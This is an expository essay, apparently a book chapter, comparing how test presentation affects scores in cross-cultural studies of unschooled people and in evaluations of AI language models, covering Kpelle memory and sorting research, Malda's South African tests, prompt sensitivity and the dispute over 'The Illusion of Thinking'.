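If Cole was right that Luria's villagers could already reason from a premise, posing the problems better should get logical answers from people who rarely give them. Kurvers's *Situated learning and logic* (2017) lists six studies, beginning with Luria's, in which people who could not read based only 14% to 30% of their answers on the premises.

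In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) gave such problems to illiterate adults with no schooling and to adults with a little. Some premises were about things unfamiliar to the participants, and others contradicted their everyday experience. With a minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience, as many of Luria's villagers had. When the experimenters told them to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately. They also justified their answers from the premises, so they had not guessed or relied on general knowledge, as Luria's villager did with the camels.

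Setting a problem on another planet teaches no logic and gives no hint of the answer. In the formula score = u × c, it should raise u, people's understanding of the task, and leave c unchanged. This is good evidence for Cole's view. When a premise contradicts experience, part of the explanation may be that the setting also makes the reasoning easier, because people no longer have to set aside what they know about the world. But when a premise is about something unknown, people have no contrary knowledge to set aside. In that case, the setting removes the man from Kashgar's excuse for not answering, because nobody else has been to the planet either.

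Because the planet helped both groups, the experiment provides little evidence about the gap between people with and without schooling. *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (Dias, Roazzi and colleagues, 2005) addresses that gap more directly. It compared middle-class five-year-olds at school in England and Brazil with poor Brazilian five-year-olds who had never been to school. Earlier studies had found that schoolchildren gave more logical answers, and that presenting the problems as make-believe helped them. The make-believe version helped the unschooled children too, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

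Changing the presentation helped less in Haan's *How illiterates interpret syllogistic problems* (2007). Haan suspected that illiterate adults were unfamiliar with the conventions of such problems, and interviewed 23 of them using a series of tasks, each meant to remove a different possible misunderstanding. Most of the changes increased the share of logical answers only slightly, though it reached 40% on one problem, about daughters.

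The exception was a task with real boxes. Haan showed people three identical red boxes, each with a ping-pong ball inside. Haan then closed the boxes, moved them out of sight, brought one back and asked what was in it. This time 70% gave the expected answer. They could evidently reason from "all the red boxes" to "this red box", at least when they had seen the balls for themselves. But the task is also easier in other ways, because nobody has to remember a sentence or trust a stranger. Haan rejected all the original hypotheses and proposed that illiterate people often do not combine separate statements to get new information.

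Haan's results suggest that "they did not understand the question" is an incomplete explanation. If unfamiliar conventions are the problem, the explanation should specify which ones, and most of Haan's guesses were wrong. The distant planet setting may have worked because it addressed the right convention.

### Why a reversal is better evidence

Robert Serpell and Jan Deregowski had found that photographs put Zambian children at a disadvantage in sorting. In 1979, Serpell asked British and Zambian children to copy patterns by drawing, bending wire, modelling plasticine and imitating the position of someone's hands. The British children did better with pencil and paper and the Zambian children did better with wire, as Malda, van de Vijver and Temane recount in *Rugby versus Soccer in South Africa* (2010). Neither group had a clear lead in the other two media. Many Zambian children make toys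 out of wire, and British children spend much of their time at school with a pencil.

Copying a pattern in wire requires perceiving the pattern, so the Zambian children's lower drawing scores cannot mean that they were generally worse at perceiving patterns. A tester who used only pencil and paper might have concluded that they were, and one who used only wire might have made the same mistake about the British children.

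If the gap had only shrunk, the result would have been harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group really is better at a task, and 80% of its members succeed (odds of 4 to 1), compared with 50% of the other group (1 to 1). If an easier version multiplies both groups' odds by nine, to 36 to 1 and 9 to 1, about 97% and 90% succeed. The gap falls from thirty points to about seven, although the first group's odds are still four times as good. A version that was much too hard would also shrink the gap, because nearly everyone would fail.

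Making the task easier in this way multiplies both groups' odds by the same number, so the first group's odds stay four times as high and the second group can never move ahead. If the second group does better on one of the versions, and the reversal is larger than chance would explain, a single difference in ability cannot account for both results. Some difference between the versions must affect the two groups differently.

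A reversal doesn't show that the groups are equal in some underlying ability, or which version tests it more fairly. A researcher who tries enough materials will also eventually find one that favours either group by luck, so it matters that there was a reason to expect the Zambian children to be good with wire.

### Rice and hand-spans

Gay and Cole (1967), in *New Mathematics Old Culture*, looked for tasks on which the Kpelle might do better than Americans. Kpelle farmers buy and sell rice by the *kopi*, a large salmon tin that holds about a pint. Traders hammer out the bottom of the tin they buy with so that it holds more than the one they sell with. Anyone who sells rice therefore has good reason to be careful about quantities.

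Gay and Cole asked people how many tins of rice were in each of four containers. Twenty illiterate Kpelle adults were extremely accurate, and twenty Kpelle schoolchildren were nearly as accurate. Eighty American adults with little education did badly, especially with the larger amounts.

The same people then estimated distances of two to six yards across a floor. When they answered in hand-spans, the Americans were clearly better. Some of the Americans seem to have estimated the distance in feet and inches and then converted it, which the Kpelle adults could not do because their units of length do not form a system. When they used arm-spans, which the Kpelle use to measure cloth and rope, the two groups of adults hardly differed.

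The Kpelle did better than the Americans at estimating rice but worse at estimating distances in hand-spans. This reversal is weaker evidence than Serpell's, because judging a volume and judging a distance may take different skills, and the Americans had no particular reason to know the size of a Liberian salmon tin. The comparison of hand-spans with arm-spans is cleaner, because the people, the floor and the distances were all the same and only the unit changed. With arm-spans the gap between the groups nearly vanished rather than reversing, but anyone who had used only hand-spans would still have badly underestimated how well the Kpelle could judge a distance.

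### Lists, stories and a fool's way of sorting

The gap in memory for words was harder to explain. In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) report a long series of attempts to find its cause. To test whether the farmers were not trying, the team offered some of them up to 60 cents for twenty minutes' work, at a time when many labourers earned 50 cents a day. The money made no difference. Telling a group of schoolchildren the words' categories, before the list or before recall, made no difference either.

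Asking for one category at a time did help. Kpelle schoolchildren who were told "Tell me all the tools I named", then asked for each of the other categories in turn, recalled an average of 16.6 of the 20 words on the first round. Children who could answer in any order averaged about 11.5 over the whole experiment.

The team also put the twenty words into stories. In one, four men want to marry a chief's daughter. The first brings five pieces of clothing, the second five foods, the third five utensils and the fourth five tools. Listeners recalled the gifts in these groups. In another, a young woman discovers that her new husband is a witch and drops objects along the path so that her parents can find her. Listeners tended to recall the objects in the order she dropped them. The random order of their earlier answers had seemed to suggest that the Kpelle could not organise what they remembered,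 but they could when the material gave them a reason to. The stories do not show how their memories compare with Americans'.

Some of the apparent disorder may have come from the scoring. Cole's team measured whether people grouped words by its own four categories, so someone who recalled the knife together with the orange it cuts would have got no credit. Scribner (1974), in *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, let people sort the items their own way first. Those with more exposure to school and modern life preferred to sort by category, while others made different groups, but everyone used their own groups to order what they later recalled.

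The best-known sorting result from this research is only an anecdote, which Joseph Glick, one of Cole's co-authors, told later. A Kpelle farmer kept grouping objects by use, such as a knife with an orange, and said a wise man would do it this way. The experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it. The farmer then sorted the objects into foods, tools, utensils and clothes, as the experimenter had wanted.

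The story shows that this one farmer could sort by category and thought it a stupid way to sort, much as Luria's Rakmat seems to have done with the hammer and the log. The objects had not changed, so the second task was easier only in the sense that the farmer now knew what the experimenter wanted. But people have probably repeated the story so often because it is funny, and it comes without counts, so we can't learn from it how many other farmers would have done the same.

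Cole's team also reported a result that their own larger study did not reproduce. They first held up objects over four chairs, and people recalled about seventeen of the twenty when each category had its own chair, but only about twelve when the categories were mixed. The chairs seemed to supply the organisation that the Kpelle lacked. In the larger study, a new experimenter worked in another part of Kpelle country. From the first round, people recalled seventeen or eighteen objects in every condition, even with a single chair. Later studies suggested that recall depended heavily on how the experimenter behaved around the chairs. If the team had tested one version with the first experimenter and the other with the second, they could have mistaken a change of experimenter for an effect of the chairs.

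### Two versions for two groups of children

Malda and her colleagues planned this comparison from the start. They spent three months visiting homes and schools in South Africa to find out which words, objects and customs were familiar to Afrikaans and Tswana children. They then wrote two versions of each of five tests, which covered short-term memory, attention, working memory, reasoning with pictures and reasoning with words.

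In the picture test, children chose the missing pieces of a drawing. A drawing in the Afrikaans version showed a swimming pool, and one in the Tswana version showed two women making porridge in a three-legged pot. In the working memory test, children judged and remembered statements such as "A soccer team has 11 players". This statement was about soccer because that was the Tswana children's favourite sport, while the Afrikaans children's favourite was rugby. Each child took the tests in their own language whichever version they got, so changing the content did not change the language.

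The 501 children were about nine years old. There were 161 Afrikaans children, 181 Tswana children from a township near the same town, and 159 Tswana children from a more rural area with less exposure to Afrikaans life. About half of each group took each version. The picture test gave these average scores:

| Children | Afrikaans version | Tswana version |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 26.5 | 20.1 |
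| Urban Tswana | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Rural Tswana | 14.8 | 18.7 |

The Afrikaans children led the rural Tswana children by almost twelve points on the Afrikaans version and by just over one point on the Tswana version. The urban Tswana children, who knew something of both cultures, did about equally well on the two versions.

Malda and colleagues then adjusted the scores for sex, school year and family wealth, which they estimated from indicators such as cars, televisions and whether a child had their own room. After this, the rural Tswana children were slightly ahead on the Tswana version, but chance could explain the difference. The adjustment needs some caution, because the Afrikaans families were so much richer that few of the Tswana children were comparable. The main result doesn't depend on it, since the gap nearly disappears in the unadjusted scores too.

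The study found that the gap vanished on the Tswana version but did not reverse. The Afrikaans children clearly outscored the rural Tswana children on the Afrikaans version of four of the five tests, while neither group was clearly ahead on the Tswana version of any test. One reason may be that the Tswana version was not very foreign to the Afrikaans children. They reported as much familiarity with its words and drawings as the rural Tswana children did, though children may say this to please the tester. The Afrikaans version was much less familiar to the Tswana children. A version as strange to the Afrikaans children as swimming pools were to some of the other children might have produced a reversal, but nobody has shown this.

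Malda and colleagues were testing an idea that Arthur Jensen had taken from Charles Spearman, who introduced the concept of general intelligence. Jensen held that gaps between groups are largest on the most mentally demanding tests because the groups differ in general ability. Malda's team replied that demanding tests usually also contain more cultural content, so either the mental demands or the content could be responsible. When they varied the content separately, the gap on the most demanding picture test depended heavily on it. This seriously weakens the case for reading the twelve-point gap as a difference in general ability, but it does not prove that content explains everything. The verbal reasoning test fits the cultural-content explanation less well, because neither group did significantly better on its own version. The team thought that the items in the two versions were not different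 enough.

### Whether the new version is just easier

When an adapted test produces higher scores, critics will say that the adaptation merely made it easier, and they are often right. If Malda's team had given the Tswana version only to the rural Tswana children, the rise in their scores from 14.8 to 18.7 could have meant that puzzles about porridge pots are easier than puzzles about swimming pools.

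The Afrikaans children's scores rule this out, because they fell from 26.5 to 20.1 on the same change of version. If one version were simply easier for everyone, both groups' scores would have moved in the same direction. The argument holds even though the same group scored higher on both versions.

The Tswana version of the working memory test was easier on average. The rural Tswana children's scores rose from 4.6 to 6.4, but the Afrikaans children's scores fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.5, so the easier items cannot fully explain the Tswana children's improvement.

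Cole's memory experiments show why both groups need to be given both versions of a test. Some observers had suggested that Africans had "concrete" minds, so the team wondered whether the Kpelle would remember more if they were shown real objects instead of being read words. The objects helped the Kpelle slightly, but they helped Americans even more, so the benefit was not specific to Africans. A researcher who tested only the Kpelle might have taken the result as support for the stereotype. Asking people to recall one category at a time also helped American schoolchildren much as it had helped the Kpelle. Because this method helps almost anyone recall more words, the Kpelle's improvement is poor evidence that the original test was unfair to them in particular.

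This defence needs two groups whose scores can both change. Educated adults already get nearly all of the simplest syllogisms right, so setting the problems on another planet could not raise their scores much, and comparing their gains with those of unschooled adults would not show whether the planet makes the logic easier. The case for the distant planet therefore has to rest on what the prompt contains and on the reasons people gave for their answers, which is reasonable evidence but weaker than a crossing of scores would be.

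### Outside the favourable version

A person who reasons correctly about a distant planet is capable of reasoning from unfamiliar premises. The experiment does not show whether they will do the same with a contract, a medicine label or a school examination, where nobody tells them to imagine another planet. Malda and colleagues cite a Brazilian study from 1985 in which schoolchildren did better at arithmetic in everyday problems, such as those at a market, than in bare calculations. A child who can solve only the market problems has an ability that the written sums do not detect, but will still fail a written exam.

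Some psychologists think abilities normally develop this way. The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition's *Culture and Cognitive Development* describes an approach in which people first acquire a skill in a particular setting and only gradually come to use it more widely. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that the wrong test concealed a general ability that was there all along. The farmer who recalls the suitors' gifts in groups has a way of organising his memory for stories, but he may or may not have one for lists.

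Cole's team reached a similar conclusion about their own results. Kpelle high-school students grouped the words without help, while people with little or no schooling did so mainly when the task supplied the structure. The team drew on research by John Flavell and others on American children, who often know how to rehearse a list but do not think of doing it. Whether people think of using a strategy matters a great deal for predicting how well they will remember a list, even though it hardly bears on whether the Kpelle can organise their memories.

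To find out whether an ability carries over, researchers have to remove the help and keep testing. Cole's team did this with the children who had recalled one category at a time. On the fifth round, without warning, the experimenter let them answer in any order. They still recalled 15.4 words, against 12.9 for the children who had never had this help, and they kept grouping the words by category. American children given the same procedure also kept the grouping, but their recall fell back to the level of those who had never had the help. Nobody checked how long the benefit lasted or whether it extended to a different list.

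The South African children also took Raven's matrices, a test that uses meaningless patterns. On Raven's, the rural Tswana children who had almost caught up on the Tswana picture test averaged 12.9, and the Afrikaans children who had taken the same version of the picture test averaged 23.8. The unadjusted gap was about 0.3 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores within a group) on the Tswana pictures and 2.2 on Raven's. Jensen could have said that meaningless patterns test reasoning more purely than drawings of porridge pots do. Malda's team could reply that abstract patterns are themselves more familiar to children from some homes and schools than from others. We can't tell from the picture test which explanation is right, because it measures only how well the children reason about things they know.

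## Experiments on AI models that keep the problem and change its presentation

Malda's team had to split each group of children in half, because a child who has worked through the porridge-pot puzzles is no longer new to that kind of test. Researchers can give one language model every version of a problem many times, because it can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. Some of these experiments have raised models' scores, as setting problems on a distant planet did for illiterate adults. Others have lowered scores that looked impressive, which raises a concern that psychologists working across cultures seldom have.

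### Giving models the help that people had

A reader of "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty" has to connect "are" to "keys" across two other nouns. Early comparisons found that people handled such nested sentences more reliably than language models, but only the people had received instructions and practice. Andrew Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, gave large models a short introductory prompt containing much less than the people's training. The models then did better than the people had, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people saw. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The prompt may have taught the models some grammar as well as the task, but the same objection applies more strongly to the people's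 training.

Extra demands of this kind do not affect all models equally. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed the idea from research on young children, who often fail a task because they cannot follow the question or hold back a tempting answer. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

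A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. A tester can therefore compare the probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" without asking the model anything. Showing the model both sentences and asking which is more grammatical is more demanding. For reasoning problems, Hu and Frank compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose from a fixed set. The less demanding method usually gave higher scores, and the difference was largest for small models.

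For the tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank compared odds instead of percentages, which largely rules out the explanation that larger models had less room to improve. On number analogies and grammar, the difference still shrank significantly as models grew, and a similar measure showed the same for predicting the last word of a passage. The Pythia family of models was largely an exception. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the less demanding methods detected its abilities earlier.

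The fourth task shows how a forced choice can make a model look better than it is. A chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people answer that the coat costs $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they strongly preferred strange answers to both. A tester who offered only the right and tempting answers would have wrongly credited the models with careful thought.

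### A dispute over simple sentences

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) tested 400 people and seven models on language comprehension questions. One item stated that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The people were right about 90% of the time, and the models as a group did no better than chance. The team suggested that models lack a mechanism for combining grammar and meaning. But scores varied widely between models. Bard, an early Google chatbot, scored below chance, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and GPT-4 got 83%.

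*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the original study had overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated the models'. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues gave the items to 120 new people. Those who could see the statements while answering scored 85.2%, and those who could not look back scored 73.0%. The original human score of 90% had also included some very easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red. An earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), gives scores for one-word answers of 76% for Falcon and 81% for GPT-4, both higher than the score of the people who could not look back.

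Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare the models with people who could not reread, because listeners normally hear a sentence only once. This is the weaker half of their case. A model can consult every word of its prompt, so the people who could reread were in the more similar position, and they outscored all the models in the original study. Their comparison is useful for studying how people understand speech, but we learn nothing about GPT-4 from a lower human score. The argument matters less for newer models, since o1-mini and GPT-5 beat both groups.

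Their evidence about the models' scores is better. Llama 2 had answered about a third of the questions wrongly, yet on every item it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so the original way of asking must have lowered its score. Rakshit's team also recruited 350 people to re-mark 840 longer answers, and overturned a mark only if at least 80% of that answer's markers agreed. The markers accepted 191 answers that Dentella's team had marked wrong, and rejected 54 that it had marked right.

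One of the disputed items said that Molly saw Mary hugging John and that Mary hugged Molly, then asked whether Molly hugged John. A model from the company Mistral replied that there was not enough information to tell, as the man from Kashgar would have. The expected answer was "no", because the test had an unstated rule that whatever the text leaves out did not happen.

Dentella's team introduced their study with sentences whose grammar GPT-3 had misjudged, such as "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which is grammatical because "dog" can be a verb. When Rakshit's team asked their 120 participants about seven of these sentences, the average judgment contradicted the canonical response on six. GPT-4o, given similar sentences, matched the canonical response on five of seven when the prompt told it to answer as an expert in generative syntax, the school of linguistics behind those responses. Seven sentences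 are a very small sample, but the model evidently had more knowledge of this kind of test than its answers reflected when the prompt did not name it.

Tests like these have become too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (2026) finds that most models, like people, do worse on hard sentences than on simpler ones. The exceptions are the weakest models, which do badly on both, and the strongest, which do well on both.

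### When familiar content does the work

Most people see that "all students read" and "some people who read are professors" don't imply "some students are professors". They are more easily fooled if "are professors" is replaced with "also write essays", because the conclusion is now believable, although the logic is the same. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave problems of this kind to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate when a valid conclusion was believable or an invalid one was unbelievable.

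They also used a puzzle in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The problem becomes much easier if the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Both people and models generally did better with realistic rules, and the models mostly did better than the people. Because both groups took both versions, the models' trouble with abstract rules is not evidence that they lack a kind of logic that people have.

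The effect has become very small in the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The set consisted of 40 arguments and three more versions of each, made by substituting nonsense words such as "blargs", swapping the premises, or doing both. Twelve models did better when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The average advantage was 10.8 points, but the advantage was under two points in the best models and as high as 46.9 in the weakest.

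The high figure probably overstates the influence of belief, because the study counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Its totals imply that a model that answered "incorrect" every time would be right on 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief agree, but on only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. It would show a "belief bias" of 52 percentage points while ignoring the content. The small figures for the best models are more reliable. Including four worked examples in the prompt lowered the average score by 3.6 points, so testers cannot assume that more explanation makes a test fairer.

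In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of well-known tasks but kept their subject matter. For example, they asked GPT-4 and other models to add numbers in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. Across eleven tasks, the models usually did better than chance on the altered version but much worse than on the standard one. The team also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the new rules, which makes it harder to attribute the lower scores to u, the chance of taking the task as intended. Still, people who have used base ten all their lives would also make mistakes in base nine, so a drop in the score does not prove that a model was only reciting.

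Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, varied the numbers in a word problem, a change that should not matter to any test-taker. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Over 60 attempts at each of four pairs of numbers, a 2023 version of GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one pair and almost never on another. It made no such errors when asked how many siblings Alice had, or how many girls there were in total, so it could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl.

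Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, did better on these problems. But the ones the team tested, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still performed unevenly across pairs of numbers on some versions. The team also suspected contamination, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on later ones.

The usual worry in cross-cultural testing is that a score is too low. A Tswana child, for example, may do badly because the test shows swimming pools. A model's score may instead be too high, because the model has encountered the standard version thousands of times. In both cases the score changes with the version of the test, but this doesn't by itself show which score is misleading. That depends on the claim being tested. The base-ten score is the relevant one for a claim that a model can keep a shop's accounts, while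 base nine is the better test of whether it understands addition in any base. Luria's villager reached the right answer about camels without using the premises, and Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, found that models also sometimes answer everyday questions correctly for the wrong reason, which a second version of the question can reveal.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

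In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
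- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must change places. With n of each colour this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. The main comparison was between reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, which produce long working, and versions that do not, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without long working did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones, and all of them scored close to zero on the largest. As the reasoning models approached the size at which they failed, they began to write less working,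 although they were mostly well below their length limits. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, did not help.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

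Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The Apple team had set such problems and counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with writing most of the reply.

Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each Hanoi move takes about ten. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models had stopped early and wrote that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials.

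The objection about River Crossing is correct, and it invalidates the results for six or more pairs. The argument about length is weaker. Lawsen admits that most models failed before nine disks, well below the limit, and thinks they chose to stop. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth. A model that stopped to save space would leave an unfinished list, not make an illegal move. The success with programs doesn't show that models can carry out the steps either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have memorized the program.

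The revised version also drops the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. The team's stated reason for the second change is that larger boats alter the puzzle; they do not say that the original problems were impossible. To test whether random choices were spoiling long answers, the team had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it failed one disk sooner. Supplying the method for Checker Jumping, which is less well known than the Tower of Hanoi, did not help either.

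Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both of Lawsen's objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached, so the model never had to write a long list. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. On River Crossing, they used only solvable problems, and the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, problems that have few solutions.

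The supposed failure on large River Crossing problems came from the test, while the failure on the Tower of Hanoi persisted through several reasonable changes of presentation. The Tower of Hanoi failure therefore reflects a real limit on what these models could do without writing a program, but it does not establish that their reasoning collapsed. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a model understands the puzzle perfectly but gets each move right only 99% of the time. It will then complete five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks almost never. Its score collapses even though its reasoning is the same at ten disks as at five.

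Real models do not slip at such a steady rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past a hundred moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in the way a model attends to earlier text build up until they push it to a wrong token. If L is the length of the task, their formula amounts to

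accuracy = the probability that X < q / (rL²).

Here r measures how noisy the model is, q is roughly the number of ways it could plausibly go wrong, and X is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. When L is small, the right-hand side is large and X is almost always below it, so accuracy stays close to 100%. Each doubling of L divides the right-hand side by four, so accuracy eventually falls fast. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three reasoning models, using 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, though it failed completely in one case. The formula gives good reason to doubt that a sudden drop in accuracy must mean a breakdown in reasoning, but accumulating slips is still a shortcoming in a model that has to do the steps itself.

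Later models have also shown sudden drops. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond some level of difficulty. They take a sudden fall as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, and expect true step-by-step reasoning to decline gradually. This inference is unsound, because their paper also includes a calculation in which a small, constant error rate produces a sharp fall on the Tower of Hanoi.

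GPT-5's scores in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also fall steeply on many puzzles. On a puzzle about placing dominoes, the model solved all five problems at normal difficulty and none of the five hard ones. On a number puzzle called Solo, however, it solved none of the five easy problems, all five normal ones and four of the hard ones. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the zero on the easy problems, so a tester should look for a fault in the prompt, the puzzles or the marking.

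In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the length of a reasoning model's written reasoning on Blocks World grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, so reasoning models do not always reduce their effort as problems get harder. All these results come from models that wrote out their own steps, and most of the models date from 2025, so the results are poor evidence about what newer models can do with tools.

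### Wording and layout

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts that Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, could lose 76 points through small changes in formatting. A human examinee would not lose that many points because the spacing on the paper had changed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for a larger Llama 2 model. It also reviews a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored highest, so a ranking based on one prompt may partly reflect the tester's choice of words.

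Those models are old, and the problem seems smaller in newer ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still sensitive. Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, scored 51.4% on mathematics problems with one prompt and 34.8% with another, according to *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews evidence that even models with high average scores can do much worse on the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and that testers often cannot predict which prompt that will be.

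Part of the loss in accuracy is unrelated to whether the model understands the question. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports an experiment with four models, seven tasks and five ways of asking for the answer, which produced 140,000 replies. Some models were far more sensitive to the answer format than others, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the grading program could find an answer in the reply. Better grading can remove this method bias without any change to the model.

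As models have taken on longer tasks, their sensitivity has also shifted to other parts of the test. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models need fewer carefully written examples but may still be sensitive to phrasing, the required output format and the tools available. Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench from a change of harness fits this. There is too little evidence on the newest models to say how much the wording of an ordinary question still affects their scores, or to assume that it no longer does.

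### Choosing the best prompt

The basic method of the human experiments works better with AI. A tester can compare a model with itself, so differences between two halves of a group cannot distort the result. But the tester has to start each attempt in a new session. Rakshit and colleagues believe that Dentella's team did not, and that a model given the same question again may have treated the repetition as a sign that its first answer was wrong. A new session also does not undo the model's training, so the advantage is greatest with newly written problems.

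Testers can easily repeat a test on an AI model with many different prompts, so they risk mistaking lucky guesses for knowledge. Luria hardly faced this risk, because each of his interviews took half a day. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each. With any one prompt it will score about 25%. If a tester tries 20 prompts and reports the best score, the expected result is about 33%, and the best prompt will seem to have uncovered hidden knowledge. Counting a question as solved if any of the 20 prompts produced the right answer inflates the score far more. The chance of at least one lucky guess per question is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, so the model would get nearly full marks.

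Testers can guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another set that contains none of the same questions or close variants of them. The guessing model's score would then fall back to about 25%, while a prompt that really helped would keep most of its advantage. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends that testers publish the exact prompt, the model's settings, the number of prompts they tried and how they combined the results, so that readers can judge how much luck could have contributed.

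Testers should use more than one prompt, because any single prompt may be a bad one. If they want to know whether a model has a dangerous skill, they should search hard for a prompt that brings it out, then confirm the result on new questions. If they want to know whether a hospital can rely on the model, its average and worst scores across prompts matter more than its best, because doctors will not all word their questions in the way that worked best.

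## Comparisons of schooled and unschooled people

Comparisons of people with and without schooling have produced many low scores that stayed low after the tester explained the task, gave an example and explained it again. If people understood a task and still couldn't do it, confusion doesn't explain their failure. But if nothing in their lives had ever called for the skill, the failure may be weak evidence about their other abilities. People can lack a skill because they have never met the kind of task that needs it, so "unfamiliar with the test" and "lacks the skill" can both explain the same low score.

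### Sorting the same cards again

Gay and Cole, who found Kpelle farmers very accurate at judging amounts of rice, also gave people eight cards to sort into two groups. Each card showed two or five triangles or squares, in red or green, so the cards could be sorted by number, shape or color. At first almost nobody could do it. People shuffled the cards for a while, looked up expectantly, and shrugged when the experimenter asked what groups they had made.

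Gay and Cole suspected their own instructions and pictures, so they changed both. The experimenter now began by sorting a different pack, with dots on it, in all three possible ways. Some people also got cards showing a woman beating rice and a man carrying a bucket, instead of triangles and squares. The demonstration led people to make more sorts, but the familiar pictures made no significant difference. The two packs together gave these results:

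| Group | Sorted once | Sorted a second way | Sorted a third way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 unschooled adults | 95% | 65% | 16% |
| 50 schoolchildren | 100% | 72% | 36% |
| 42 unschooled children | 95% | 48% | 10% |

Among the unschooled adults, 35% did not find a second way to sort and 84% did not find a third. Most of the schoolchildren also failed to find a third way, so school made less difference than one might expect.

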